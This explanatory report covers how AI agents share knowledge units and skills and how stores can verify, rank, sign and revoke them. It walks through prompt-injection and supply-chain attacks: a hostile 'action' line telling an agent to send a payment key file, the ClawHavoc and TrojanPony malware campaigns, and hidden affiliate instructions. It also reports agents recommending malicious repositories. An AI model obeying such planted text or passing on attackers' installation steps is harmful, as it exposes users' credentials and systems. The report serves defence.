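# How to verify, rank and revoke the solutions that AI agents share

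## What AI agents share, and how a shared solution reaches an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own. It reads files, runs commands, calls outside services, and uses the results to choose its next step. Agents increasingly start a task by looking up how someone else did it. They may find a short note about a pitfall, an answer to a technical question, or a skill, which is a folder of instructions for a type of task. Each of these is an entry in a store, a service that keeps solutions and gives them to agents on request. Every entry has a contributor, the person or organisation answerable for it, even if their agent wrote the text.

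The agent that uses a shared solution often has no connection to the agent that wrote it. It may act on a solution that another company's agent wrote an hour earlier, and its user may never see that solution. Somebody therefore has to decide which solutions to trust and how much an agent may do based on one. Somebody also has to withdraw solutions that turn out to be wrong or malicious after many agents have read them.

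### Why agents repeat each other's mistakes

Whatever an agent learns after its model's training ends is held in its context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time. Unless someone saves it, it is lost when the session ends, and the next agent has to start from nothing. Mozilla.ai, a company that Mozilla set up to build open AI tools, describes the usual sequence in its post *cq*: the agent reads some files, writes code that fails, triggers an automated build, works out why the build broke and starts over. Every agent that meets the same obstacle spends time and computing on repeating these steps. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, imagines an agent in San Francisco spending 20 minutes on a bug that an agent in London solved five minutes earlier.

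Programmers once had the same problem and partly solved it by asking questions in public. Questions on Stack Overflow peaked at over 200,000 a month by 2014, according to Mozilla.ai, but had fallen to 3,862 in December 2025. People now ask a model in private, and the answer stays in the chat.

One hint that agents often rediscover the same things comes from SAP, the German software company, where selected teams run a shared memory store for their coding agents. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that by 22 July 2026 the agents and their users had contributed 900 lessons. Of these, 483 yielded 1,144 separate memories, and the other 417 added nothing to the store. Developers who looked through some of the 417 found that almost all repeated knowledge already there. Their review was preliminary, and the agents were all inside one company.

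It is harder to measure how much sharing saves. The makers of Spark, a shared memory for coding agents, made an early attempt in *Smarter Together* (Tablan, Taylor and colleagues, 2025). They gave three models about 1,000 data-science problems in Python, once without help and once with Spark's recommendations. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded every answer from 1 (code that does not work) to 5 (correct, complete and well written).

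| Model | Mean grade alone | Mean grade with Spark | Answers graded 1 or 2, alone | Answers graded 1 or 2, with Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (small, open) | 4.23 | 4.89 | 180 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.50 | 4.91 | 110 | 16 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 4.78 | 4.83 | 40 | 24 |

The weakest model gained most and the strongest barely improved, which matters because today's agents run on models much stronger than all three. Spark's memory held about 34,000 pieces of library documentation and a set of hints that did not come from agents doing real work. The team had an older model, GPT-4o, attempt a problem, showed it the accepted answer, and asked it to write the guidance that a developer might have given. These problems came from the same collection as the test, so some of the gain may be recall.

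The averages also combine the benefit of shared experience with the benefit of looking up documentation. Tablan and colleagues examined six problems whose grades rose from failing to perfect, and in three of them the documentation alone was enough. In one, the user had asked for a library called Dask, but the model had used commands from another library, Pandas.

Tablan and colleagues call their results a lower bound because models' training already covers common data-science problems well, and they argue that notes on new or private software would help more. That is plausible for new software, but the test still has a flaw, because its hints were far better matched to the problems than a stranger's notes would be. The results show that a good hint at the right moment helps a weaker model a great deal, but not whether a store of other people's hints would contain that hint.

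### Three kinds of store

Mozilla.ai released cq in March 2026 as open-source software. The name comes from "colloquy" and from the radio call that invites any station to answer. Its entries are knowledge units, short structured notes that each state a problem, explain it and tell the agent what to do. Agents reach the store through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Mozilla.ai's technical guide, *Architecture*, sets out the format with a sample unit about payments:

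| Part of the unit | What it holds | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An identifier, a version, subject tags | Payments, error handling |
| Insight | A one-line summary, a fuller explanation, the action to take | (placeholder text) |
| Context | Languages, frameworks and setting in which the advice applies | TypeScript and Python, on a server |
| Evidence | Severity, a confidence score, counts of confirmations and organisations, dates of first sighting, last confirmation and last query | 847 confirmations, 312 organisations |
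| Provenance | Who proposed the unit, who approved each promotion, and when | Two promotions, each with a named approver |
| Lifecycle | Status, kind (pitfall, workaround or tool recommendation), rule for ageing, links to related units | Pitfall; loses standing after 90 days without confirmation |

The sample's numbers are invented. It dates its first sighting to January 2025, more than a year before cq existed.

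A unit can be stored in any of three tiers. The local tier is a small database on the developer's machine, and nothing leaves it unless someone promotes it. The organisation's tier holds what colleagues' agents have in common. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), the project's founding proposal, gives the example of a company database that needs a timeout of 30 seconds instead of the default five, which is useful to know only inside that company. The top tier is a public commons for advice that holds anywhere, for instance that a certain release of a 3D graphics library lacks a certain shape. A company's units reach the commons through its own reviewers, who remove anything specific to the company. An individual may nominate a local unit directly. Human reviewers make the final decision on both routes.

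The software has been catching up with that plan. An outside developer's note from around the time of the launch, also titled *cq*, reports that the local and team stores and a review dashboard worked, but the commons, identity checks and content filters existed only as designs. Later that spring Mozilla.ai opened a hosted service, which it describes in *cq exchange*. The service gave users private space and let any agent query a public commons. Only Mozilla.ai's staff could add to that commons, which avoids most of the trust problem but also loses most of the benefit of sharing. As of June 2026 outsiders still could not contribute, but the company was building a process to review their contributions.

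Stack Overflow opened its own version, Stack Overflow for Agents, as a beta in June 2026. An agent searches the site before it spends effort on a problem. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post. Agents and developers who later try the solution report whether it worked, what they had to change and under what conditions. The site takes three types of post:

- A Question sets out an unsolved problem, with what the agent has tried and where it is stuck.
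- A TIL ("today I learned") tells the story of one fix: what broke, what failed, what worked and the root cause.
- A Blueprint describes a reusable design for a kind of system, with its trade-offs and the conditions under which it fails. Stack Overflow holds Blueprints to the highest standard, since a bad one can mislead every agent that builds such a system.

Each agent belongs to a person who has claimed it with a Stack Overflow account, and the agent's record counts towards that person's standing. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* reports that a person must approve each post before it is published. Stack Overflow describes a weaker safeguard, in which the instructions that the agent loads tell it to show the draft to its user before posting. If that instruction is the only safeguard, an agent that skips the step can still publish.

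The largest stores by far are the skill registries. A skill is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md, which has a short metadata header followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference material. An agent loads the skill when a task calls for it. Fulcra Dynamics (2026), a company that publishes a skill on ClawHub, the marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw, advertises that users can install it with a single command. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents' online communities, describes agents that themselves install, refine and share skill files as reusable procedures.

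The other big registry, skills.sh, belongs to the web-hosting company Vercel. In February 2026, Vercel's *Skills Night* (2026) reported over 69,000 skills and 2 million installations. By October, according to Jones's *Agent Skills*, the registry listed a million skills, which users had installed nearly 280 million times. If both counts measure the same thing, the number of skills grew about fourteenfold in eight months and installations 140-fold. Some companies keep their own registries. At the marketing firm Brainlabs, Jones writes, employees in any job can submit a skill, and a person reviews it before it goes out to everyone's agents.

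Anthropic created the skill format and published it as an open standard in December 2025. On 22 October 2026 it donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had founded with Block and OpenAI. The donation consisted of the name, the logo, the web domain and the project's home on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). By then, more than 70 agent platforms supported the format. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain it as individuals.

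The standard defines how to write a skill, but each registry decides who may publish one and who checks it. Anthropic has proposed that the maintainers write security guidance for people who write and install skills, and that they publish versioned releases. KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) points out that the specification had no version number until the transfer.

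### The path of one entry

Mozilla.ai's favourite example shows how an entry gets from one agent to another. Web services answer each request with a numeric code, and 200 means success. In the example, the payment service Stripe rejects a request because it has received too many at once, but it returns 200 and puts the error in the body of its reply. An agent writes a payment program that checks only the code, so the program treats rejected requests as successful. After some debugging, the agent finds the cause.

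The agent now proposes a knowledge unit. Automated checks look for personal data, hidden instructions and poor quality, and the unit enters the local store with a middling confidence score. In the sample record, a colleague approves it for the organisation's store five days after the first sighting, and another reviewer approves it for the public commons twelve days later. These steps make up admission, where people first decide whether to trust the unit. A reviewer can easily check that the advice is clear and free of company secrets. Checking that it is true would mean flooding Stripe with requests and reading the replies, and the record names the approver but does not show whether anyone ran this test. Spark uses software for admission. In the version that *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes, a filter rejects malicious contributions, a second check rejects worthless ones, and a contribution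 that restates an existing insight becomes supporting evidence for it.

Some time later, a developer elsewhere in the company asks another agent to add Stripe payments to a shop. This agent has the cq skill installed, with instructions to query the store before it uses an unfamiliar service. It searches for the tags "api", "payments" and "stripe". The local store returns nothing, and the organisation's store returns one unit, with a confidence score of 0.94. If there were forty results, the agent would probably read only the top few, so whoever controlled the ranking would control which advice it saw. In Spark, ranking depends on how relevant an insight is and on a trust estimate that the service builds from users' feedback.

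The agent then reads the unit and writes code that inspects the body of every reply, and the error handling works on the first attempt. How far an agent should trust a unit depends on what it is about to do with it. Here the risk was low, because the extra inspection does little harm even if the claim about Stripe is false. If the unit had told the agent to install a package or switch off a security check, the same score of 0.94 would have been a much weaker reason to follow it.

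Afterwards the agent can confirm that the unit worked or flag it as wrong or out of date. If Stripe changes its replies, the unit's keepers must revoke it, which means declaring that nobody should rely on it any longer. cq's format has a field that points to a replacement, and its design retires units that nobody has queried or confirmed for a set period. Neither measure changes the shop's payment program, which still contains code that an agent wrote based on the unit.

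Skills reach an agent in the same way, but in fewer steps. A user can install one with a single command, and the agent may follow its instructions the same afternoon. Since 24 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude has also been able to receive skills without that command, directly from the MCP servers to which a user has connected it. Shopify, HubSpot and Atlassian were among the first to offer such skills, which change whenever the server's operator updates them. The user decides once whether to connect the server, and that decision also admits every later version of the instructions. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* notes that Anthropic's announcement does not explain how anyone reviews them.

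### Hashes, signatures and other basic tools

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. An agent that recorded the hash of the Stripe unit last week can detect whether someone has edited it since. The agent can't tell from the hash who made the edit or whether the original advice was good.

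The contributor uses a secret key to compute a signature over the exact contents of the file. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the secret key approved those contents. However, someone who steals the key can also sign files, and an honest contributor can sign a file that contains a mistake.

Provenance is the record of where an entry came from, who approved it and how it changed. In cq it consists of the proposer's identifier and the list of promotions. Provenance shows people where to direct a complaint, and if a contributor turns out to be hostile, it lets a store's operators find everything else from the same source.

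Reputation is a score that the store computes for an entry or a contributor from past reports. In Wilson's design, an agent's reputation rises after it shares an insight and three other agents independently confirm that the insight solved their problem. Stack Overflow awards reputation for verifying other people's posts instead of for writing new ones, which gives contributors a reason to do the less interesting work of verification. Any such score also gives dishonest contributors a motive to fake reports.

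A sandbox is an isolated environment, with no access to real accounts or data, where someone can run a skill's scripts and see which files they open and which network addresses they contact. One example is Alibaba's OpenSandbox, which went to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) on the same day as the skill standard.

### Why plain text is risky

The Stripe unit contains only a few sentences and no program, so it is nearly harmless to a human reader. Text like this can still be harmful to an agent, because a language model receives its user's request, the files it has opened and the entry it has just retrieved as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from information. Prompt injection exploits this with text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction.

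Suppose a hostile contributor adds a line to the unit's "action" field, advising the agent to send the shop's configuration file to a certain address for diagnosis if the error persists. A program that searches for malicious code would find no code in that line. But the agent can use the network and already has the configuration file open, which contains the key to the shop's payment account. Its user granted this access so that it could build the payment page, and the agent follows the contributor's line with the same permissions, so the contributor doesn't need a password. The agent can send the file within seconds, between two ordinary-looking steps, whereas a programmer who read the line on a web page would have to copy and send the file by hand and would have time to wonder why.

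An entry can do damage without containing a suspicious instruction. Techstrong.it, writing about cq, describes a range from subtle inaccuracies to harmful instructions inside solutions that otherwise look valid. For example, a unit might give a slightly wrong rule for when to retry a failed payment. An agent would write that rule into a shop's program with its user's full authority, and the program would keep charging customers twice long after the session had closed.

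## What can go wrong with contributed solutions, and how often it has

A wrong rule for retrying payments could reach a store in several ways. A criminal might plant it, or a payment company might write it to make a rival's service look unreliable. An honest developer might misread the documentation, or someone else might take over the developer's account and post the rule. The text could be the same in every case, so a reviewer can't tell these contributors apart by reading the entry.

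When a store's operators find an error, their response should depend on who contributed it. They should distrust everything a criminal has ever contributed, but a careless developer's mistake needs only a correction. If someone stole a contributor's account, the operators should return it to its owner with the older entries intact. If a company contributed the error for profit, its other entries may be accurate, but they should carry a label showing who profits from them.

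*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes three of these contributors in its threat model: malicious authors, attackers who take over a previously harmless skill, and negligent developers. It leaves out the self-interested contributor, but one appeared on ClawHub within months.

### Malicious contributors and their campaigns

In February 2026 the security company Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign.

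The 335 skills offered popular features such as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube summaries and automatic updates. About 29 of the names were slight misspellings of ClawHub's own. The documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program to install first. Windows users downloaded it in a password-protected ZIP archive, which antivirus programs couldn't scan. Mac users copied a command from a text-sharing site into their terminal. The command fetched a script from the attackers' server, which then downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, documents and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. None of this malware was in the skill's own folder, where a scanner would look for it.

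The other six skills used different methods. Two searched a prediction market as described, but one line among hundreds gave the attacker control of the user's computer during an ordinary search. Another was presented as a weather tool but sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address.

By 16 February ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of harmful ones had risen to 824. Their share of the registry had fallen from 12% to roughly 8%. ClawHub added automatic scans. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the registry from February to May and still found five harmful skills that the scans had not blocked. Two of them used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, with a new server behind it.

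Other attackers copied real projects. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign that the security company Island traced to about 7,600 GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. Public registries carried over 600 listings for these fake tools, and some reprinted the attackers' description, including the malicious link. Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories, though a download does not show that anyone ran the file.

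The newest campaign, TrojanPony, began in July 2026. Its operators cloned popular coding skills and advertised the clones as improvements. According to ABP Live's *AI Coding Tools के नाम पर साइबर ठगी*, a Hindi news report, the security firm AIR Security had identified more than 400 public repositories linked to the campaign by 26 November. The clones worked as advertised, so a user who tried one would have noticed nothing wrong. Meanwhile, a genuine program's updater loaded a malicious file that the attackers had placed beside it, and the file installed malware on Windows.

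JFrog, a company that stores and distributes software for developers, had counted 969 malicious skills by May 2026, according to the press release *JFrog Report Surfaces Need for Rapid DevSecOps Change in AI Era* (2026), carried by CIO Influence. The count comes from an analysis of 18.2 billion software files and packages of all kinds, so it can't be used to calculate what share of skills are malicious. Some of the 969 may be skills that Koi had already found.

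A few contributors can produce most of the malicious skills that a study finds. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced 54.1% of their 157 confirmed malicious skills to one actor, who used a template to imitate known brands. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, includes 703 from ClawHub that came from only 50 accounts, or about 14 each. Banning one such account removes many malicious skills at once, but banning one account would have achieved little against FakeGit, which spread its 7,600 repositories over about 6,600 accounts.

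### Vendors, careless authors and stolen accounts

The self-interested contributor on ClawHub published a skill called money-radar for comparing banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges, aimed at users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Unit 42 found that whenever an agent used the skill, it first had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. Each product came with a link that earned the publisher a commission, and the agent's instructions were to always use these links in what looked to the user like neutral advice.

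Money-radar did not steal passwords, so a skill like it is hard for a malware scanner to catch. Its recommendations may even have been reasonable. Shopify's skills presumably favour Shopify too, but the user knows who wrote them.

Nobody has measured how common hidden promotion is. The nearest figure comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who found that 26 of the 1,218 skills in their sample had instructions that subtly alter an agent's decisions, for instance by biasing its choice of tools. They deliberately filled the sample with rare problems, so this figure can't be used to estimate how common such instructions are among skills in general.

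Careless contributors are much more common than malicious ones. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, identifies 34 ClawHub skills that contain passwords or access keys. Some contributors seem to have left their own keys in by accident. The paper also reports that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills fetch material written by outsiders, such as web pages or forum posts. An attacker can put a hostile instruction in that material and get it to the agent without changing the skill.

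Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, measured this kind of exposure separately from bad intent. They examined 6,309 listings on the ClawHub and skillsmp registries and rated how much damage each skill could do with the access it uses. Of the listings with high or critical exposure, 315 looked malicious or suspicious and 1,306 looked benign. A store that screens only for hostile intent would pass about four out of five of these high-exposure skills.

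An honest contributor can also lose control of a skill without having a password stolen. Some registries store only a link to a GitHub repository. If the owner renames their GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old link to the new account, but the old username can become available. An attacker who registers that username and creates a repository with the same name as the original ends the redirect and supplies the skill to everyone who follows the old link.

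*Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 skills open to this takeover through seven repositories. Users had downloaded one of the skills 2,032 times. The researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, so more skills were probably exposed. They registered the old account names themselves to keep attackers out. TrojanPony's operators went further and hacked 20 of the repositories linked to their campaign.

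### When an attack can happen

At submission, an attacker has to get past whatever check the store makes, and can keep trying as long as accounts are available. The ClawHavoc attackers uploaded dozens of near-identical skills under names with random endings, so operators who removed one copy still had many others to find.

Approval does not end the danger, because the content may change afterwards, as money-radar's list of products could at any time.

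A malicious entry that gets approved does little harm if no agent picks it, so attackers also try to raise its ranking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw many malicious skills with high download counts and warn that attackers can inflate these counts. One FakeGit repository was a copy of a project with over 67,000 stars. The copy had 63 stars of its own, enough to look established at a glance.

Popularity was a weak guide to safety even where nobody had obviously faked it. Pandey and colleagues sorted skillsmp's listings into three bands by stars and found signs of a threat in 5.8% of the least popular band, 7.4% of the middle one and 6.6% of the most popular. On ClawHub, where they measured popularity by downloads, the share fell from 4.6% to 2.0% as popularity rose. They left out the most popular skills on both registries. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined the 100 most used skills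 on skills.sh and found no critical problems.

Removing a malicious skill may not end the attack. Unit 42 describes fake updaters that scheduled a recurring task on the user's computer, and the task kept contacting the attackers' server after the skill was gone. A removed skill may also return under another name. Attackers could also abuse the removal process by reporting a rival's sound entry as malicious. None of the campaigns above did this, but a store that removes entries based on reports has to expect it.

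### Harmful code, harmful instructions and false advice

A malicious skill can do damage through code that a computer runs or through instructions that an agent follows. Most malicious skills contain both, which has led researchers to describe similar attacks in opposite ways.

Liu, Chen and colleagues identified 632 harmful elements in their 157 malicious skills, with 84.2% in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in scripts. Yet *MalSkillBench* classes the large majority of its 703 skills from ClawHub as code attacks and describes attacks by instruction as scarce. Both can be right because one attack can use both instructions and code. In ClawHavoc, Mac users followed a written request in SKILL.md to download a program, and that program did the damage. A store that inspects only scripts would miss the request, and one that looks only for attempts to manipulate the agent might mistake it for a normal installation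 step.

Some attacks do rely on taking control of the agent. Of the 157 skills, 16 tried to override the agent's instructions without fetching any outside program, 110 fetched and ran outside code without trying to override instructions, and eight did both. Concealment is common whatever the method. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 131 confirmed malicious skills, 82 of which hid their purpose behind a harmless cover story. In 34 of those 82, the hidden part was a malicious installer.

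Advice that is merely false or outdated has no such signs. A knowledge unit that recommends last year's command looks like one that recommends this year's, so a scanner has nothing to flag. None of the studies of skills tested whether the skills' advice was correct. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 skills in the registries' indexes were no longer at the address given, although the format was only about five months old, which gives a rough hint of how fast these collections age. Outdated advice is harder to notice than a dead link because an agent can follow it without getting an error message.

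### Why the estimates differ so much

Published figures for the share of skills that are bad range from 0.16% to 46.8%. One of the lower figures comes from *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), who ran a detector over seven registries and reviewed its 620 hits by hand. The table compares the main counts.

| Count by | Skills examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory | A warning from the marketplace's own scanners | 46.8%, 23.0% and 6.0% |
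| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious in an audit, with each finding validated | 341 (11.9%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 on two registries | A model's threat score above a threshold | 338 (5.4%) |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 on two registries | A pattern from a list of severe ones | 5.2% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mainly on ClawHub | Malicious on manual review, which was incomplete | 76 (1.9%) |
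| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 on seven registries | Flagged by a detector and confirmed by hand | 400 (0.27%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 on two registries | Harmful behaviour in a sandbox, confirmed by two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |

The 5.2% and 0.16% figures are the most useful to compare, because both teams collected their skills from the same two registries, one month apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues searched each skill for 14 patterns without running it. At least one pattern appeared in 26.1% of skills, and 5.2% had a pattern that the team had rated severe in advance, such as disguised code or a script that downloads and runs another program. The team describes these severe patterns as strongly suggesting malicious intent, but nobody judged the intent behind each skill. A legitimate tool for testing a company's defences would often match one of these patterns.

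Liu, Chen and colleagues also began by searching for patterns, which left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the total, a number similar to the first study's. They then ran every candidate in a sandbox stocked with fake keys to see whether it sent them anywhere. This flagged 762 as suspicious, and two reviewers agreed that 157 of those were malicious, so only about one in 27 of the candidates did provable harm.

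The true number is higher than 157. Each sandbox run lasted at most 60 seconds. Of the 413 unconfirmed candidates the team reviewed, 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired in that time, and another 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that 1.9% rate holds for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, the sandbox missed about 78 such attacks. The dormant triggers could add more, but nobody knows how many are harmful.

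The registry and the date also matter. Koi examined ClawHub during a large campaign, while the two studies by Liu's teams used registries that collect skills from GitHub. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined ClawHub at about the same time as Koi and confirmed only 76 malicious skills, but they say they had no time to review everything their detectors flagged.

Some findings were also overstated when repeated. In the same report, Snyk counted 1,467 skills with a security issue of some kind, including careless handling of passwords. The headline on the company's website, Snyk (2026), called these "1467 Malicious Payloads", and Wang and colleagues repeated that claim in their paper.

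The marketplaces' own figures are the least reliable measure of how many skills are malicious, partly because their scanners seldom agree. Holzbauer and colleagues, who collected 238,180 skills, suspected that the scanners raise false alarms because they check a skill without its surrounding project. For example, a skill that reads cloud passwords looks alarming by itself but is ordinary in a project for managing cloud accounts.

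To test this, they drew a random sample of skills that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had rated as risky, which left 2,887 pairs of a skill and its repository. A model then judged whether each repository's code and documentation fitted the skill's stated purpose. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) had a repository that itself looked suspicious. Two researchers also inspected 18 repositories by hand and considered all of them benign.

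This is good evidence that the scanners flag far too many skills, but it doesn't show that 99.48% of flagged skills are safe. The model judged the repository from short extracts, so a malicious skill in a respectable project could pass. FakeGit and TrojanPony copied real projects, which gave their skills a convincing context. The test also left out ClawHub, where the 46.8% came from and ClawHavoc took place, because it hosts skills without a surrounding GitHub repository.

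Pandey and colleagues faced a different problem of definition. About a third of the listings in which they saw any threat were hacking tools openly published as such. Excluding these would lower their rate from 5.4% to somewhere under 4%. They also read in full 140 of the listings judged benign and found no missed threat.

Studies that confirmed each case suggest that provably malicious skills make up well under 1% of the skills in registries that draw on GitHub. The share can reach 12% in an open registry under attack, as it did in ClawHub. A particular user's chance of installing a malicious skill depends on which skills the registry's search shows first, so neither figure measures it.

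### Evidence on knowledge units and answers

All of these campaigns and counts concern skills or other software that users install, and none involves a knowledge unit in cq or a post on Stack Overflow for Agents. Their absence is weak evidence that the two services are safe, because attackers have had little to attack. Both services are new, and cq's commons was still closed to outsiders in June 2026.

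The closest evidence comes from Island's tests of FakeGit, which Help Net Security describes. The researchers asked agents to find a free tool without giving them a link. Gemini and ChatGPT recommended the same malicious repository as their first choice for connecting to Walmart. Claude Code, asked for a skill that writes film-style prompts, recommended a legitimate one, but in the same answer it passed on a malicious repository's installation steps, which told the user to download a program and click past a Windows security warning. In other runs it inspected that repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

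The agents found a stranger's text by searching, mistook it for real documentation and passed on its advice, much as an agent does with a shared answer. The attackers still needed a user to install something. An attack through a knowledge unit would not need that step if the agent could act on the advice itself.

Many skills also resemble knowledge units in form. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that 88.5% of the skills they examined contained only instructions and no scripts. Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of a weakness, but text-only skills had weaknesses too.

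## Recording who contributed a solution and proving it is unchanged

For each of the 121 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found open to takeover, the registry had stored a link but no fingerprint of the files behind it. If those files changed, the registry had nothing to compare them with. Software distributors have dealt with this problem for years by recording exactly which files someone approved and tying that record to a person or company that can be held to account.

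### Signing an entry, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to publish a skill for taking Stripe payments in Python. The skill's folder contains SKILL.md and a settings file, packages.toml, with the web address from which the computer downloads Python packages.

The developer first defines the exact contents to be hashed. Two programs can save the same text with different line endings, or the same record with its fields in a different order, and each version has a different hash. A folder may also contain a symbolic link, which points to a file elsewhere on the computer, and someone could change that file without changing the folder. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a script for the company Workloft that records where such a link points but never opens the linked file.

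It is harder to prove that a knowledge unit is unchanged. cq stores a unit's advice in the same record as its confirmation count and the date of its last query, so a signature over the whole record would fail as soon as another agent looked the unit up. A store therefore has to sign only the advice and its context. Skills on ClawHub present a similar problem, because ClawHub can add its own summary file to a skill's folder, which changes the folder's fingerprint. According to the command reference *Skills*, OpenClaw does not reject an installed skill for that reason alone.

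Next, a program computes a hash for each file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It then hashes the manifest, which gives one fingerprint for the whole folder. If an attacker changed one line in packages.toml to make Python packages come from the attacker's server, the skill's description and listing would stay the same, as Airia, a software company that found a harmless file of this kind in a real skill, points out. But the hash of packages.toml would change, and so would the folder's fingerprint. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened; SHA-256, the usual method, produces hashes of 64 characters.

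| Item | As approved | After one changed line |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 3f9a… | 3f9a… |
| packages.toml | b27c… | e81d… |
| Manifest | 70d4… | 19fb… |
| Developer's signature on the manifest | Valid | Fails |

The last row is necessary because anybody can compute a hash. An attacker who controls the download page could replace the file, the manifest and the published fingerprint together, and all three would still match. But the attacker can't sign the new manifest as the developer without the developer's secret key. A community tool called Skillsign signs skill folders with a key that it creates on the contributor's machine. ClawHub rates *Skillsign* "suspicious" because the registry's scan found sensitive capabilities in the tool.

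The developer then records the signature in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can quietly delete from. If a thief uses the developer's key, the developer may notice a signature in the log that they never made. If users accept only logged versions, the log also prevents a store from showing a chosen victim a different version from the public one without leaving a trace.

Checking that an entry is in the log takes little data. The log's software hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. To prove that an entry is included, the log's operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the user recomputes the final one. For a log with one entry for each of the million skills on skills.sh, the proof would need about 20 hashes, since 2 to the power of 20 is just over a million. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would take up about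 640 bytes. Somebody still has to watch the log, because a contributor who never checks it will not discover the theft.

### Verifying a download and pinning it

On the user's side, the agent's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, checks the signature against the developer's public key and requests the log's proof. It should do this before the model reads any of the text, because a hostile instruction can take effect as soon as the model reads it.

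An option to ignore unsigned files can weaken the check. NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes for its own software, and the signature covers every file in the folder, but its sample command for verifying a skill includes this option. An attacker could then add a third file to the Stripe skill, perhaps a settings file that some tool loads automatically, and the check would still succeed if the two original files were unchanged. A stricter check would reject any file not listed in the manifest.

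ClawHub's users have less to check. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes a publishing process in which a skill is scanned, evaluated and summarized in a Skill Card. The last step is labelled "Sign (proposed)". ClawHub's release notes (2026) show that a command for verifying skills was added on 25 May, in version 0.18.0 of the registry's tool. In July 2026, OpenClaw's documentation still described a missing signature as informational and said that ClawHub's server decides whether a skill passes. As of that month, ClawHub therefore did not require a signature to publish a skill or to pass verification. Anyone who took over the server could presumably make the command approve a malicious skill.

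If ClawHub itself has traced a skill to its source, the command does give the user a link to a commit, an exact snapshot of the code. Git, which stores the code, identifies each commit by a hash, so an attacker who took over an abandoned GitHub name couldn't put different files behind the link. OpenClaw's software does not count a source as traced if the publisher merely declared its address.

After verifying an entry once, the user can pin it. Alfred and Bob did this for all 60 skills, plugins and local packages on Workloft's main agent computer, none of which had been pinned as a whole before. A script computes one hash for each and checks them all every night, which takes about six seconds. If any files have changed, it sends a message listing them. The script will not accept a new version until the change is 14 days old, unless someone overrides the delay and gives a written reason.

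Alfred and Bob tested the script on ten planted cases, including an added line of instructions, a new script, and an edit that kept the file's size and faked its date. It handled all ten correctly, including one in which nothing had changed. An older scan, which reads only certain configuration files, caught none of the planted changes they tried it on. The test was small and they designed it themselves, but a perfect score is to be expected because detecting changed bytes is easy. After an alert, as they note, someone has to read the changes and decide whether they are safe, which is the hard part. The 14-day delay gives other people time to discover an attack, but it also holds back urgent repairs.

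Pinning a solution by version number is weaker than pinning it by hash. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each publication creates a version record that nobody can change, and according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the registry's tool records installed versions in a lock file. Users who rely on the version number must trust ClawHub to keep that record intact, because they have no hash of their own to check the files against. For plugins, OpenClaw's software also compares the download with a hash. Because ClawHub sends that hash with the file, the comparison catches a damaged download but would not catch a compromised registry.

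### Who stands behind the key

Attackers can sign skills too. The ClawHavoc attackers could have signed all 335 of theirs, and every signature would have been valid. SkillLedger, a small open-source project for signing skills, gets this wrong in its advertising, which says that someone silently swapped 341 skills on ClawHub for malware and that signatures at installation would help close the gap. Koi's audit instead describes skills that were built to deceive. Checking that such a skill is unchanged only confirms that the user received the attacker's version.

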